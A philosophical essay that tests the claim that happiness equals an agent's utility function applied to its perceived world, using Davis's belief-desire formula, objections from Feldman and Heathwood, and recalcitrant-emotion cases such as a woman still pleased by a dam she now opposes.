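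Davis measures belief on a scale from −1 to +1. As Feldman explains, +1 means that the person is certain a proposition is true, −1 that they are certain it is false, and 0 that they have no view either way. The scale measures only confidence, whether or not the person has evidence. Desire has a similar scale, with aversion below zero, but it has no upper or lower limit, because however much a person wants something, they could want it more. Thought has no degrees, since a proposition is either on the person's mind or it isn't.

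To find out how happy someone is at a given moment, take every proposition P they are thinking, multiply how much they believe it by how much they desire it, and add up the results:

h = Σ b(P) × d(P)

In Feldman's example, Bob wants to be healthy, wealthy and wise. He wants each to degree 10, is certain that he has all three, and cares about nothing else at the moment. His happiness is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If he became certain that he was poor, the second term would change to −10 and his happiness would fall to 10.

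Only a person's current desires count. Heathwood uses this to answer the philosopher Christine Vitrano, who objected to Davis's theory with the example of Sue, an actress who longed for fame and is miserable now that she has it. Sue has what she used to want, but she now wants obscurity and free time, and she knows she has neither. The identity should also imply that Sue is unhappy, provided that F represents what she values now.

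To measure happiness over a longer period, Davis averages the momentary scores, while Feldman and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman add them up. If Helen lives for a hundred years at a steady 10 and Bob lives for fifty at a steady 11, Bob has the happier life according to Davis and Helen does according to Kahneman. Feldman sees no deep disagreement, since Davis is measuring average happiness and Kahneman total happiness.

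### From expected utility to Davis's sum

Suppose an agent's utility function consists of separate concerns. For each proposition P that the agent cares about, F adds d if P is true and subtracts d if P is false. If the agent thinks P has probability p, the expected contribution of P is

p × d + (1 − p) × (−d) = (2p − 1) × d

Probabilities run from 0 to 1 and Davis's degrees of belief run from −1 to +1, so the simplest conversion is b = 2p − 1. The expected contribution of P is then b × d, which is the term for P in Davis's formula. Adding these terms for all the agent's concerns gives the expected value of F, even if learning about one proposition changes the probability of another.

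The example of the agent who was 90 percent sure that a friend was alive shows that the two methods agree. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a degree of belief of 0.8. The agent's desire for the friend to be alive has degree 10, so Davis's formula gives 8, the same as the expected utility.

The derivation assumes that the value of one thing does not depend on another. Most people want a hot dog bun only if they have a sausage to put in it, but a utility function of this form adds the same amount for the bun with or without the sausage. Treating the complete hot dog as a single object of desire would solve this case, but many of the things people value depend on each other like this, and combining them all would bring us back to assigning a single value to a whole world.

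Another assumption is that F falls as far below zero when P is false as it rises above zero when P is true. Suppose someone wants to win the lottery to degree 100 and is thinking about their one-in-a-million chance. Their degree of belief is almost −1, so Davis's formula gives a happiness of almost −100. If F instead added 200 for winning and nothing for losing, it would fit the player's preferences just as well, but its expected value would be 0.0002. Davis's version follows from where he puts zero on his scales of belief and desire. It seems wrong here, since few people are in despair while they think about a lottery ticket.

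Finally, Davis counts only the propositions a person is thinking about, whereas F covers everything they care about. If Bob stops thinking about his health and wealth and thinks only about his wisdom, his happiness falls from 30 to 10, although his values and beliefs have not changed. The sum therefore equals expected utility only for an agent who is thinking about everything it cares about at once.

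### Bob and Phyllis start the car

Bob and Phyllis are setting off on a trip. Bob understands how the car starts, and as he turns the key he thinks that the starter relay, starter motor, choke, and ignition system are each working and that they will soon be on their way. He wants all five things, but he wants the first four only because they will get the car moving. Phyllis knows nothing about starter relays and thinks only that they will soon be on their way. The car starts, and the two have equally big grins and the same rush of warmth. If every desire has a strength of 10 and every belief is certain, Davis's formula gives Bob a happiness score of 50 and Phyllis a score of 10.

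Feldman then supposes that Bob has been taking a logic class and also thinks about combinations, such as the relay and the motor both working. With about 30 such thoughts, he would be about 30 times as happy as Phyllis.

The identity avoids this problem if F applies to whole worlds. A world in which the car starts contains a working relay, a working motor and the start of a trip, and F assigns one number to all of it. Thinking about the starting system in more detail does not add to that number. The mistake comes from giving each thought its own value and adding the values.

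Feldman adopts a solution that Davis hinted at in a footnote, which is to count only what a person desires for its own sake. Bob and Phyllis would then both score 10. But suppose Bob wants to get going because of the fun he will have at Lake Winnipesaukee, and he isn't thinking about the lake as he turns the key. His desire for fun explains his other desires, but it can't count because it isn't on his mind. If the desire to get going doesn't count either, because it depends on the desire for fun, then Bob gets no happiness from the car starting. Feldman concludes that Bob's desire to get going must count as a desire for something for its own sake, since it is the most basic desire he has in mind.

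A utility function over whole worlds can connect the trip to the lake through probability, because Bob is more likely to have fun there once the car starts. But this works only if F can depend on the lake while Bob isn't thinking about it, and the dreamless sleep case counted against allowing that.

### Lois and the dinosaur

In Feldman's example, Lois is showing some children round a museum, feeling neither happy nor unhappy, when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. Lois thinks about this. She very strongly wants not to be eaten by one, and she is certain she won't be, since dinosaurs are extinct. Davis's formula multiplies this desire by a belief of +1, for certainty, so the thought should make her very happy. But Feldman says, plausibly, that she feels no different, because she had always taken it for granted that no dinosaur would eat her.

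A defender of the identity can answer the Lois example if F applies to everything she believes. She was just as sure before she reached the skeleton that no dinosaur would eat her, so F(O(W)) has not changed and neither should her happiness. Davis's formula goes wrong because it gives a thought no weight until it occurs to her, then gives it full weight. But the identity cannot account for sleep unless it is restricted in some way to what the agent has in mind, and a restriction like Davis's would again imply that Lois's happiness changes when the thought about dinosaurs occurs to her.

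Davis (1981), in *Pleasure and Happiness*, distinguishes being happy that something is so from its making you happy. He is happy that he went to Redford High School, in the sense that he is glad of it, but it no longer makes him happy. For that, he would have to be happy enough about it that he tended to be happy when he thought of it. This distinction does not let us say that Lois is merely glad that dinosaurs will not eat her, because according to Davis, how happy someone is that something is so depends on how much they desire it. He no longer cares much about having gone to Redford High, whereas Lois wants to stay alive more than she wants almost anything else.

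Heathwood accepts that the example refutes Davis's theory, and probably most other desire-based theories of happiness. He replies that "desire" has two senses, which Melinda Vadas described in 1984, and that only one of them matters to happiness. In the affective sense, to desire something is to be emotionally drawn to it. People who want children in this sense will be sad, disappointed or angry if they can't have any. In the other sense, people desire whatever they intentionally pursue. A student who uses a rule of logic because it shortens a proof wants a shorter proof, but may feel nothing about it. The philosopher David Lewis called some desires "warm" and others "cold".

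Davis drew much the same distinction in 1984, although he did not apply it to his theory of happiness at the time. He wrote that people find the objects of their "appetitive" desires appealing and view them with pleasure, whereas "volitive" desires rest on reasons and respond to value judgements. Volitive desires are better evidence of what a person will do, and appetitive desires of what they will enjoy. In a later paper about Ayn Rand's theory of emotion, Davis suggests that values, as Rand understood them, are the things people desire volitively.

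Lois's desire to avoid dinosaurs is cold, so on Heathwood's revised theory it adds nothing to her happiness. It would become warm if she briefly thought that a live dinosaur was loose in the museum. She would then very much want it not to eat her, and on realising her mistake she would be happy and relieved. Heathwood finds a precedent in David Hume, who observed that uncertainty makes passions stronger.

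This reply preserves a desire-based theory of happiness but counts against the identity. Lois would give up almost anything to escape a dinosaur, so F ranks the worlds in which one eats her extremely low, but her affective desire was zero. If Heathwood is right, happiness is given by a different function, built only from what an agent feels drawn to or repelled by.

The two functions can also disagree about which of two worlds is better. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) discusses two examples from a later book by Feldman. Nicko is trying to give up smoking and is ashamed of wanting his next cigarette, but he lights it. Otto, a rigid moralist, visits an unfriendly and ungrateful neighbour in hospital because he believes it is his duty. Both men know they are doing what they chose to do, and neither takes pleasure in it. Feldman concluded that pleasure is more than belief and desire. Fanciullo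 replies that Nicko's strongest "genuine" desire (Fanciullo's term for affective desire) was not to smoke, and that Otto's was to stay away from the hospital. They acted on stronger behavioural desires. But if we work out their utility functions from their choices, as economists often do, F will rank smoking and the hospital visit higher.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, had already used this distinction to decide which desires matter to how well a person's life goes. He contrasts being disposed to try to get something with being genuinely attracted to it. There is some reason to take affective desire seriously, because he did not invent it to answer the Lois case.

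### A cracker in a waiting room

Haybron objects that some pleasures seem to have no effect on happiness. In Heathwood's version of the example, you are in a dull waiting room, neither bored nor cheerful, and you eat a saltine cracker. You enjoy the taste, so you want it in the affective sense, and you know that you are getting it. But Haybron doubts that you are any happier. He thinks even much more intense pleasures, including orgasms, can pass through consciousness without making a person happier.

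Feldman replies that you are happier, but only slightly and only for a few seconds. If Grandma was on the whole an unhappy person, nobody would change their mind on learning that she once enjoyed a cracker, though they might take some small comfort in thinking she was a little happier while she ate it. Davis would agree, because he identifies pleasure with occurrent happiness. He grants that a cup of coffee will not make a derelict a happy man, but insists that the man was happy while he enjoyed it. Davis does distinguish pleasure from pleasant bodily sensations, which contribute to happiness because people are happy to have them.

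Heathwood thinks Haybron's objection gets some of its appeal from an ambiguity. If someone asks whether the cracker affected how happy you are, they may mean how happy a person you are, and the answer to that is obviously no. But when he considers only how happy you were while eating it, he still sides with Haybron. For several weeks, he had headaches a few times a day, each a burst of intense pain lasting three or four seconds. He had to stop whatever he was doing, but he does not believe they made him unhappy.

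Heathwood's solution is to leave out desires for one's own present sensations. He compares the cracker with a subway train that finally arrives after a wait. Even if both give you exactly the same amount of pleasure, he thinks only the train makes you slightly happy, because you are happy that it has come. In another comparison, a melancholy man gets no happiness from solitary sex but gets a little when his baseball team hits a double.

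In an apparent counterexample, Heathwood imagines a food lover in a drab waiting room who tries a radish canapé with salmon mousse and finds it superb. She may well be happy, but perhaps because the canapé is much better than she expected, or because it is funny to find one there. She may also be happy that she is having this taste. Heathwood counts a desire that she be having this taste toward happiness, but not a desire for the taste itself.

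This would be difficult to test. Anyone who has a severe headache for an hour instead of four seconds will mind the fact that they have it, so the aversion that counts and the one that doesn't will occur together. In the brief cases where they might occur separately, people have to judge whether they were slightly happy or not happy at all, and Heathwood admits that we may not be good at this. Feldman's answer is simpler, and it is more plausible for the cracker than for the headaches.

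The disagreement matters to the identity because people prefer worlds with pleasant sensations in them. You would probably pay something for the cracker, and Heathwood would presumably have paid much more to get rid of the headaches. If those sensations made no difference to happiness, F would include them and H would not, even though the person was fully aware of them and cared strongly about them.

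### Wanting to be unhappy

Davis places no limits on what a person can desire, and Feldman uses this to construct a strange case. A person who is neither happy nor unhappy, and has no other thoughts, acquires a single desire, of strength 5, to be unhappy at that moment. If he is certain that he is unhappy, the formula gives 1 × 5 = 5, so he is happy and his belief is false. If he is certain that he is not unhappy, it gives −1 × 5 = −5, so he is unhappy and his belief is again false.

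Now suppose he accepts Davis's theory and quickly works out what it implies. When he notices that he believes he is unhappy, he infers that he must be happy. He then notices this new belief and infers that he must be unhappy. Feldman calls this emotional ping-pong, and suggests that one way to end it would be to give up Davis's theory.

Davis told Feldman that it was hard to imagine anyone who wanted to be unhappy. Feldman answered that he thought he knew some people who did. He added that it may be hard to imagine somebody wanting their desires frustrated, but it is not so hard to imagine somebody wanting to be unhappy, and this difference alone may show that happiness is not the satisfaction of desire. This inference is weak because people can want a thing under one description and not under another. Someone who thought H₂O was a poison might want a glass of water but not a glass of H₂O.

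The rest of the problem can arise without such an unusual wish, for any agent that cares about its own happiness, as almost everyone does. *The Utility of Pleasure Is a Pain for Decision Theory* starts from the observation that nobody doubts people desire happiness and pleasure for their own sake.

Suppose the rest of the world, as the agent perceives it, is worth G, and that F adds k for every unit of the agent's own happiness. If the agent knows how happy it is, the identity requires that

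H = G + kH

and so, unless k is 1,

H = G / (1 − k)

Let G be 10. If the agent doesn't care about its own happiness, k is 0 and its happiness is 10. If k is 0.5, its happiness is 20, because it is happy about the world and also happy about being happy. If k is 0.9, its happiness is 100. If k is 1, no level of happiness satisfies the equation. If k is 2, the solution is −10, so the agent is unhappy and would be more unhappy if the rest of the world improved.

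For someone who values only their own happiness, G is 0 and k is 1, so the equation becomes H = H. Every level of happiness satisfies this, so the equation doesn't determine how happy they are.

The equation might not apply to an agent that is wrong about its own happiness. But occurrent happiness is a feeling, and a theory would be odd if it allowed people to want to be unhappy only if they could not tell how they felt. A defender could instead leave the agent's happiness out of F before applying F to the perceived world. Happiness would then equal G, which avoids the circle. But G is not the agent's utility function, because it leaves out something the agent values.

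### Pleasure or desire first

Heathwood's final theory combines his replies. To be happy that something is so is to believe it and desire it affectively, as long as it is not one of your own present sensations. Your degree of happiness about it equals the strength of your desire. Unhappiness works the same way, with aversion in place of desire. Your overall happiness at a moment is your total happiness about things minus your total unhappiness about things. If a woman is happy to degree 4 that the sun is shining and unhappy to degree 7 that her brother won't return her calls, she is unhappy overall to degree 3. Heathwood sees no need to exclude things people want only as a means to something else, since whether a desire is affective already determines whether it counts.

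Feldman's own theory also calculates happiness by addition, but it adds up pleasure and displeasure. The pleasure it counts is being pleased about something for its own sake, which doesn't require a pleasant sensation. Bob might be pleased to degree 8 that he will soon be at Lake Winnipesaukee and displeased that it is motorcycle week in nearby Laconia, which counts as −23. If nothing else pleases or displeases him at the moment, his happiness is −15. Lois is not pleased that no dinosaur will eat her, so the thought adds nothing to her happiness. The theory also fits Feldman's character Glum, who comes to believe that his career will go well but is too depressed to take pleasure in it.

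Feldman's theory fits these cases easily because being pleased is so close to being happy. Davis proposed calculating happiness from beliefs and desires, which we can try to identify without knowing how happy the person is. To apply Feldman's theory, we need to know what pleases the person, and a utility function does not supply that.

According to Fanciullo, the two approaches are the same theory. If the desires are genuine, to be pleased about something just is to desire it and believe that you are getting it, and any example that refuted one theory would refute the other. He thinks that Feldman's objections apply only to cold desires. He counts Glum's among these, though this is less convincing than in Lois's case, since people usually feel strongly about their careers.

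Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, answers Heathwood's 2022 paper with an example about bossaball, a sport from one of Heathwood's own examples. Barbara is watching a game in a bar. She is depressed without knowing it and feels completely numb. When the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him to leave the game on because she hopes to start enjoying it. He does, and she feels nothing. Smithies argues that her desire to keep watching is affective because it disposes her to feel pleasure when she gets what she wants, and that her depression only blocks the pleasure. So she has an affective desire and believes that it is satisfied, but she is not pleased.

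Heathwood could answer that Barbara's desire is no longer affective. Vadas described affective desire as something a person feels now, and Barbara feels nothing. She wants the game on only because it might cheer her up. But this answer relies mostly on the feeling to explain happiness. Smithies warns that if we define affective desires as those that always bring pleasure when people think they are satisfied, it becomes trivial to say that satisfying them brings pleasure. Heathwood avoids outright circularity by treating affective desire as basic and explaining pleasure in terms of it. He says he mentions pleasure only to help readers recognise which desires he means.

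Smithies instead explains desire in terms of pleasure. To desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena enjoys imagining that Demetrius returns her love and is pained because he doesn't. If Smithies is right, a person's desires partly reflect what they would enjoy imagining, and a match between happiness and desire would be much less surprising. Such a match also wouldn't support the idea that happiness consists in an evaluation, since the evaluation would itself consist in a disposition to feel pleasure.

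Helena's case also raises a question about what counts as the perceived world. She is certain that Demetrius does not love her, so Davis's formula gives her a large negative score and leaves out the pleasure of her daydream. Fanciullo similarly questions whether happiness requires belief. He could enjoy imagining himself throwing a strike in a major league baseball game while knowing that he wasn't even in the same city. A person who loved the sight of wet roads might keep enjoying a mirage after learning that the road was dry. Fanciullo tentatively concludes that seeing themselves as getting what they genuinely desire is enough to make people happy, whether or not they believe they are getting it. On this view, O(W) would have to include appearances and imagined scenes, and one could no longer calculate its value from the probabilities the agent assigns to real worlds.

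### Satisfaction with a whole life

Davis's formula gives separate values to Bob's thoughts about his health and his wealth. Life satisfaction theorists ask for one evaluation of everything together, so their theories are closer to the identity in this respect. Feldman describes a version on which people are happy if they want their life as a whole to go a certain way and think it is. He calls this "global" preferentism, in contrast to "local" theories like Davis's, on which Bob could be happy simply because he wanted a hot dog, a bun and some mustard and thought he was getting them.

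The Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories of well-being agree in every case with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the global desire theory, and may be the same theory. On such a view, a person is satisfied if they judge that their life, overall, is one they want. If the same is true of happiness, a life satisfaction theorist could describe it with a utility function that ranks whole lives, applied to the life the person believes they are living.

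Bob and Phyllis are not counterexamples to this theory, since neither would become more satisfied with life by counting the parts of a starting system. But the theory does not explain occurrent happiness well. Someone can enjoy a hot dog without considering how their life is going, and John Peck's evaluation of his whole life probably did not rise and fall within the minute he was happy about his transplants. Heathwood therefore thinks researchers should measure happiness moment by moment rather than by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives.

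The life satisfaction theorist's function also covers less than F does. Suppose a man who is content with his life reads that an earthquake has killed thousands of people in a country he has never visited. He values their lives, so the world he now perceives ranks lower under F, and the identity implies that he is less happy. But his own life is still going just as he wanted, and if asked about it, he may give the same answer as the day before.

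## Changing one's mind about value while mood stays the same

The commenter who wrote out the identity had reason to doubt it because they had sometimes changed their mind about whether something made the world better, but were still just as happy to see it. For such a thing X, F(W + X) − F(W) had changed while H(O(W + X)) − H(O(W)) had stayed the same, which suggested to the commenter that F and H were different functions.

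Suppose Ines passes a new dam on her way to work. She rates the dam at +4 relative to a world without it, and her happiness rises by 4 whenever she sees it. Later she concludes that the dam does more harm than good, and her rating falls to −2. According to the identity, seeing it should now lower her happiness by 2. But she enjoys the sight as much as before, and her happiness still rises by 4.

Changing the unit of F could turn −2 into −20, but not into a positive number, so the direction of the mismatch doesn't depend on how we scale F. Ines is therefore also a counterexample to the weaker claim that happiness and utility put perceived worlds in the same order. That conclusion depends only on her attitudes after she changed her mind. The earlier period makes the case easier to believe, because she remembers being pleased by a dam she approved of, and she feels the same now.

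A defender could object that the example compares the wrong worlds. Ines already knows that the dam exists, and it is doing no more damage when she comes round the bend than it was a minute earlier. The only change in the world she perceives is that she is now looking at something she likes to look at. If she values the view at 4, F(O(W)) also rises by 4. Her happiness would have dropped by 6 when she learned about the harm, and the view would still raise it by 4 from the new level.

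This is a fair objection, but a small change to the example avoids it. Suppose Ines hears on the radio that a second dam of the same kind has opened in a valley she will never visit, so she has no view to enjoy. She is delighted by the news, although she thinks the world is worse for it. She is therefore happier even though the world she perceives has gained a dam that she rates at −2.

### New beliefs and new values

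Ines may have changed her mind because she learned something about the dam. Suppose she rates a dam that lets salmon through at +5 and a dam that kills them at −5. At first she was 90 percent sure the salmon could get past, so the dam's expected value was 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. Then she read a survey of the river and her confidence fell to 30 percent, which lowered the expected value to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2. O(W) has changed even though she values the same things as before.

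Or she may have known from the start that the dam would kill the salmon, but not minded. Then she spent a summer on an undammed river and came to care about wild fish for their own sake. Her beliefs about the dam are the same, but F has changed.

Taken literally, the commenter's formula describes only the change in values. F(W) is the value of the real world, so if the dam was killing salmon all along, F(W + X) − F(W) was −5 both before and after Ines read the survey, and only her estimate of it changed. But people would ordinarily say in either case that she had changed her mind about whether the dam made the world better. The identity also predicts a change of feeling in either case, since F(O(W)) depends on both F and O.

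The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein defends the theory that emotions arise from beliefs and desires, which makes a similar prediction. In an example from Reisenzein (2009), Mary learns that a politician called Schroiber has become chancellor. She comes to want this only later, when she reads about Schroiber's political programme, and then she becomes happy about an election result she already knew. The example also shows how hard it is to find a change in values without a change in beliefs, since the programme presumably taught her something about what Schroiber would do.

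### Explaining the report away

The reader answered such reports by saying that the person must be mistaken about their values or their happiness. Ines might be wrong about her own judgement, perhaps because her friends oppose dams and she has picked up their way of talking. We can check this against her behaviour. If she votes against new dams and gives up a weekend every month to campaign for the removal of this one, it is hard to believe that she secretly wants it to stay. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, make a similar point about phobias. Someone with a phobia may seem to believe that the harmless thing they avoid is dangerous, but the rest of their behaviour fits that belief less well. For example, a man with a phobia of flying may happily let his children board a plane, though he would try to stop them if he really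 thought it was likely to crash.

Ines may also still hold her old belief that dams do good alongside her new one, and the old belief may explain her pleasure. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, argues that beliefs sometimes resist revision just as emotions do, and cites experiments in which discredited information went on influencing people. But F(O(W)) would then have one value for each belief, and a defender of the identity would have to explain why her happiness follows the belief she disowns and not the one she votes on. Pendoley notes that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum suggests people in such conflicts switch between two judgements and never hold both at once. Such switching would rescue the identity if Ines approved of the dam whenever it pleased her. One could test this by asking her whether she approved of the dam while she was smiling at it.

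People misjudge their feelings too. If Ines's rating had slipped from +4 to +3, we couldn't trust her to notice whether her pleasure had faded by the same amount. She is less likely to have mistaken a drop of 2 for a rise of 4. She may misremember how she used to feel, and the dam may once have raised her happiness by 8. Then she is wrong to say that she is equally happy to see it, but it still pleases her, and the identity implies that it should not.

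Feelings can also take time to change after a person changes their mind. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes someone who takes fright at a large, brightly coloured snake, then recognises it as a harmless species and calms down. Someone who dreams that their partner was nasty to them may still be angry in the morning. If Ines read the survey yesterday, her pleasure may be left over in the same way. But if happiness and the evaluation are one state, there can be no delay between them. A defender who allows a delay is treating them as cause and effect. Some feelings also persist indefinitely. In Hagit Benbaji's *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013), Jane was bitten by a dog as a child and cannot stop fearing dogs, even a puppy that she knows to be harmless. If the dam still pleases Ines after ten years, her feelings are probably not about to change.

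Or Ines may not be thinking about the salmon, which is the most plausible explanation if she is only driving past. Suppose the dam's good points contribute +4 to Davis's sum and the dead salmon contribute −6. Her sum is 4 when she thinks only of the good points and −2 when she also thinks of the salmon. If this explanation is right, her smile should disappear when a passenger mentions the salmon, as many people's would. But it is easy to imagine Ines answering that she knows all about the salmon and that nobody should have built the dam, but she can't help loving it.

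The remaining reply is that the commenter means something else by "happiness". If the word means judging that things are good, Ines's pleasure was never happiness, and the identity implies nothing about it. A less arbitrary version borrows Heathwood's view that enjoying one's own sensations does not make a person happy. Like the pleasure of the cracker in the waiting room, Ines's pleasure at the sight of the dam might then not be happiness. But this version does not cover the second dam, which Ines never sees. It also does not cover a football fan who has come to think that his old college should disband its team because of head injuries. He knows that every win makes this less likely, yet he is thrilled to hear on the radio that the team has won. Heathwood counts a fan's small pleasure in a baseball double as happiness, so he would have to count this too.

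### Whether any observation could count

The commenter complained that the reader had set up the claim so that nothing could count as evidence against it. Most of the replies are true of some people, and a defender who can choose among them after hearing a report can explain away any report. This is a good reason to distrust the replies, but it does not show that the identity is false. Any claim about feelings has to allow for people who misdescribe their own feelings, and the commenter's only evidence was introspection. In the end, the commenter said they had no definitive grounds for rejecting the identity.

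The replies have different consequences, so one study could test several together. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who like dams and give half of them, chosen at random, an accurate account of the damage that dams do. To find out what participants really think, they could let each one give £50 either to a fund that builds dams or to one that removes them. They could then announce that a new dam had opened far away, remind everyone about the fish, film their faces and ask how they felt. After a month, they could repeat this with another dam.

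Some participants would presumably switch their money from building to removal. If the news still pleased them as much as everyone else, even with the fish fresh in their minds and a month to adjust, a defender could hardly explain the result by mistakes, delays or inattention. If the news now displeased them, the commenter's experience would start to look like an error or a rare case. A defender who refused to accept any result would be treating the identity as a definition and no longer making a claim about the feeling that made people smile.

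### Afraid of flying

Philosophers have studied similar conflicts in other emotions. D'Arms and Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists even though the person makes a judgement in tension with it. Grzankowski starts from this definition. The standard example is someone who is afraid of flying but believes it is safe.

Such cases have turned many philosophers against cognitivism, the theory that an emotion is, at least in part, a judgement. According to cognitivists, to fear a dog is partly to judge that it is dangerous, so someone who fears a dog they consider harmless must judge both that it is dangerous and that it is not. Armitage (2025) explains in *Preparing for the worst* that most philosophers in this debate think this makes the person out to be too irrational. If F represents value judgements, the identity is a cognitivist theory of happiness and has the same difficulty.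 It implies that Ines judges the second dam to be an improvement, even though she has just told us that it makes things worse.

Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. A pencil can look bent to someone who knows it is straight, and there is nothing wrong with that person. Grzankowski objects that something does seem wrong with fearing a dog while judging it harmless, and that a consistent person would change one attitude or the other.

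Philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong with recalcitrant emotions. According to Armitage, Michael Brady argues that such an emotion inclines us to accept an appraisal we have already rejected, and uses our attention and energy to prepare for a danger we don't believe in. Armitage replies that people are not irrational just because they feel an inclination. Someone watching a campfire may feel a brief urge to put a hand in the flames, and a frightened passenger who boards the plane anyway may deserve credit for being rational. Sabine Döring sees no irrationality until the passenger acts on the fear or reasons from it. Armitage adds that a passenger can start planning what to do in a crash without judging that a crash is likely. In Armitage's view, the mistake is to plan as if a crash were likely without the kind of reason that would normally justify doing so.

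Brady, Döring and Armitage disagree about what is wrong with the passenger, but they all accept that someone can be afraid of flying while believing it is safe. A defender of the identity has to say that happiness differs from fear in this respect, but it does not seem to. A man may be pleased to hear that a rival's excellent book has failed, even though he thinks that it deserved to succeed and that readers are worse off.

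Fear of flying may be a less clear case than it looks. D'Arms and Jacobson point out that some people who dread flying may really have panic attacks and fear the panic itself. They are right that they will panic, so their fear does not conflict with their beliefs. The fear might also reflect a tiny chance of something terrible. If a passenger gives a crash a probability of one in ten million and a value of −100 million, the risk lowers the expected value of the trip by 10, which might explain some unease. But it does not explain why a passenger who believes the drive to the airport is more likely to kill them is afraid on the plane and perfectly calm in the car.

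Pendoley also argues that emotions usually respond when beliefs change, much more than sensations do. Most people stop being afraid of the snake. But if happiness is identical to the agent's utility function applied to the world it perceives, there can be no exceptions.

### Glum gets good news

Ines's opinion of the dam gets worse and her pleasure stays the same. In Feldman's example of Glum, beliefs improve and unhappiness stays the same. Glum is a graduate student who badly wants to write a good dissertation, publish papers and get a good job, and he expects to do none of these. He is also depressed. A counsellor uses cognitive behavioural therapy to give him a more realistic view of his considerable talents, and he comes to believe that he will publish some papers and find a good job. He thinks about this and feels no better. (In a companion example, a drug cheers up a student called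 Susan without changing her beliefs or desires.)

Suppose Glum wants the papers and the job to degree 10 each, and his degree of belief in each rises from −0.8 to 0.8. According to Davis's formula, the contribution of these two thoughts to his happiness rises from −16 to +16. Feldman says that Glum's happiness doesn't actually change. He accepts that people are typically happier when they think things are going their way, but calls the connection "merely contingent", meaning it could fail to hold.

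A defender could reply that Glum has other gloomy thoughts that cancel the good news. But it would be a coincidence if they grew by exactly the right amount, and Feldman can stipulate that they did not. Fanciullo replied that Glum's desires are cold. But Feldman describes Glum as disappointed before the therapy, so the defender has to explain why Glum cared enough about his career to be disappointed by his prospects but not enough to be cheered by the good news. Depression may well block pleasure without blocking disappointment, but then happiness depends on something besides Glum's beliefs and the strength of his desires.

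Reisenzein's version of the belief-desire theory can allow for this. He recommends treating an emotion as a feeling caused by a belief and a desire, rather than as a compound of the two. A cause can fail to have its usual effect when something interferes, as depression might in Glum's case, and an effect can outlast its cause, as when anger outlasts the dream that provoked it. But on this theory the feeling is a separate state from the belief and the desire, so adopting it means giving up the claim that happiness is the agent's utility function applied to the world it perceives.

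### What F stands for

Whether Ines refutes the identity depends on what F measures. In the thread, the commenter and the reader agreed that F is higher for the world a person considers more valuable. On this reading the counterexample succeeds, because Ines is happier to learn that she lives in the world with the second dam, which she considers less valuable. The identity would also fail if F were derived from her choices, since she votes against dams.

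A defender can instead let F measure affective desire, meaning how strongly Ines feels drawn to things. She still feels drawn to dams, so F assigns the second dam +4 and the identity still holds. Reisenzein and Junge (2011) describe a similar choice between theories of emotion. According to one, Mary is happy about Schroiber's election only if she firmly believes it happened and evaluates it as good for her. According to the other, which they favour, she has to believe it happened and desire it.

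Davis's account of the two kinds of desire suggests why a person's feelings might stay the same when they change their mind. Heathwood reports that Davis likened volitive desires to beliefs and appetitive desires to aches and pains. A survey of dead salmon can change what Ines believes, but her appetitive desires might persist, as an ache usually does after a good argument.

But if F measures affective desire, it no longer represents what a person thinks best. Heathwood discusses Vitrano's example of a Catholic priest who strongly desires an affair with a parishioner. The priest recognises that the affair would be wrong, and he would lose his reputation and livelihood over it. Heathwood holds that getting what he desires would in itself add to the priest's happiness, although the consequences would make him very unhappy overall. So, leaving the consequences aside, F would assign the affair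 a high score even though the priest thinks it is wrong. The original idea was that happy people perceive the world as matching what they value, and few people would say that the priest values having an affair.

F would also predict people's choices poorly. Anyone who knew only what Ines feels drawn to would expect her to vote for more dams. People do sometimes act on their feelings against their judgement. Pendoley mentions Huckleberry Finn, who hides Jim, a man escaping from slavery, despite having concluded that he should not. So neither function predicts everything people do, but affective desire often leaves out the preference a person acts on.

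This reading also brings back the worry about counterevidence. Heathwood describes Annika, who once loved watching an unusual sport and has wanted to see it again for years. She is instantly happy when she finds it on television in a foreign bar, but after a few minutes she realises that it bores her, and her happiness goes. Heathwood says that by then she no longer wants to be watching, since she would let anyone change the channel, so this isn't a case of someone getting what she wants without being happy. That is plausible, and her indifference about the channel is some evidence for it that doesn't depend on her mood. We have no such evidence about Ines. If the only sign that she still desires dams is that they please her, we should expect her desire and her pleasure to agree.

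A defender could look for F in some process that psychologists can study separately. In *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion*, Bonard argues that rapid, low-level appraisals operate on pairs of beliefs and desires and drive the other parts of an emotion, including the feeling. Perhaps Ines appraises every dam as good news before she has time to think. If researchers could measure such appraisals without asking people how they felt, they could test the claim that happiness follows the appraisals. But F would then be a quick reaction that Ines rejects whenever she considers the matter.

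### People whose feelings and judgements agree

A better reply is that we have to choose between these readings only when a person's attitudes conflict. People with circular preferences have no utility function, but decision theorists do not think they refute decision theory. A defender could say that Ines is in a similar position, because she ranks one world higher in judgement and another higher in feeling, so there is no single F to apply. If a person's judgements, choices and affective desires all gave the same ranking, F could stand for any of them, and the identity could hold on every reading.

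Grzankowski's argument that recalcitrant emotions are inconsistent with our judgements partly supports this reply. If happiness were like an itch, nobody would expect it to fit an opinion about salmon. But Ines might feel she ought to stop being so pleased about dams, and other people might agree.

There is still reason to reject the reply, because Ines's preferences are not circular. She ranks every world with an extra dam below the same world without it and votes accordingly, so she has a valid utility function. Her feelings conflict with it, but decision theory doesn't require an agent's feelings to match its preferences.

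She is probably not making a mistake, either. Armitage quotes Döring's view that it would be "counterproductive" to require emotional experiences and value judgements to always match. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Emotional Self-Dissonance*, argues that we experience things emotionally through all our projects, commitments, relationships and habits, and that some tension among these is inevitable. An engineer who has spent thirty years building dams, and now thinks they do harm, will probably still care about them in ways her new opinion does not cover. If Ratcliffe is right, hardly anyone is free of such conflicts, and the identity would apply to very few people.

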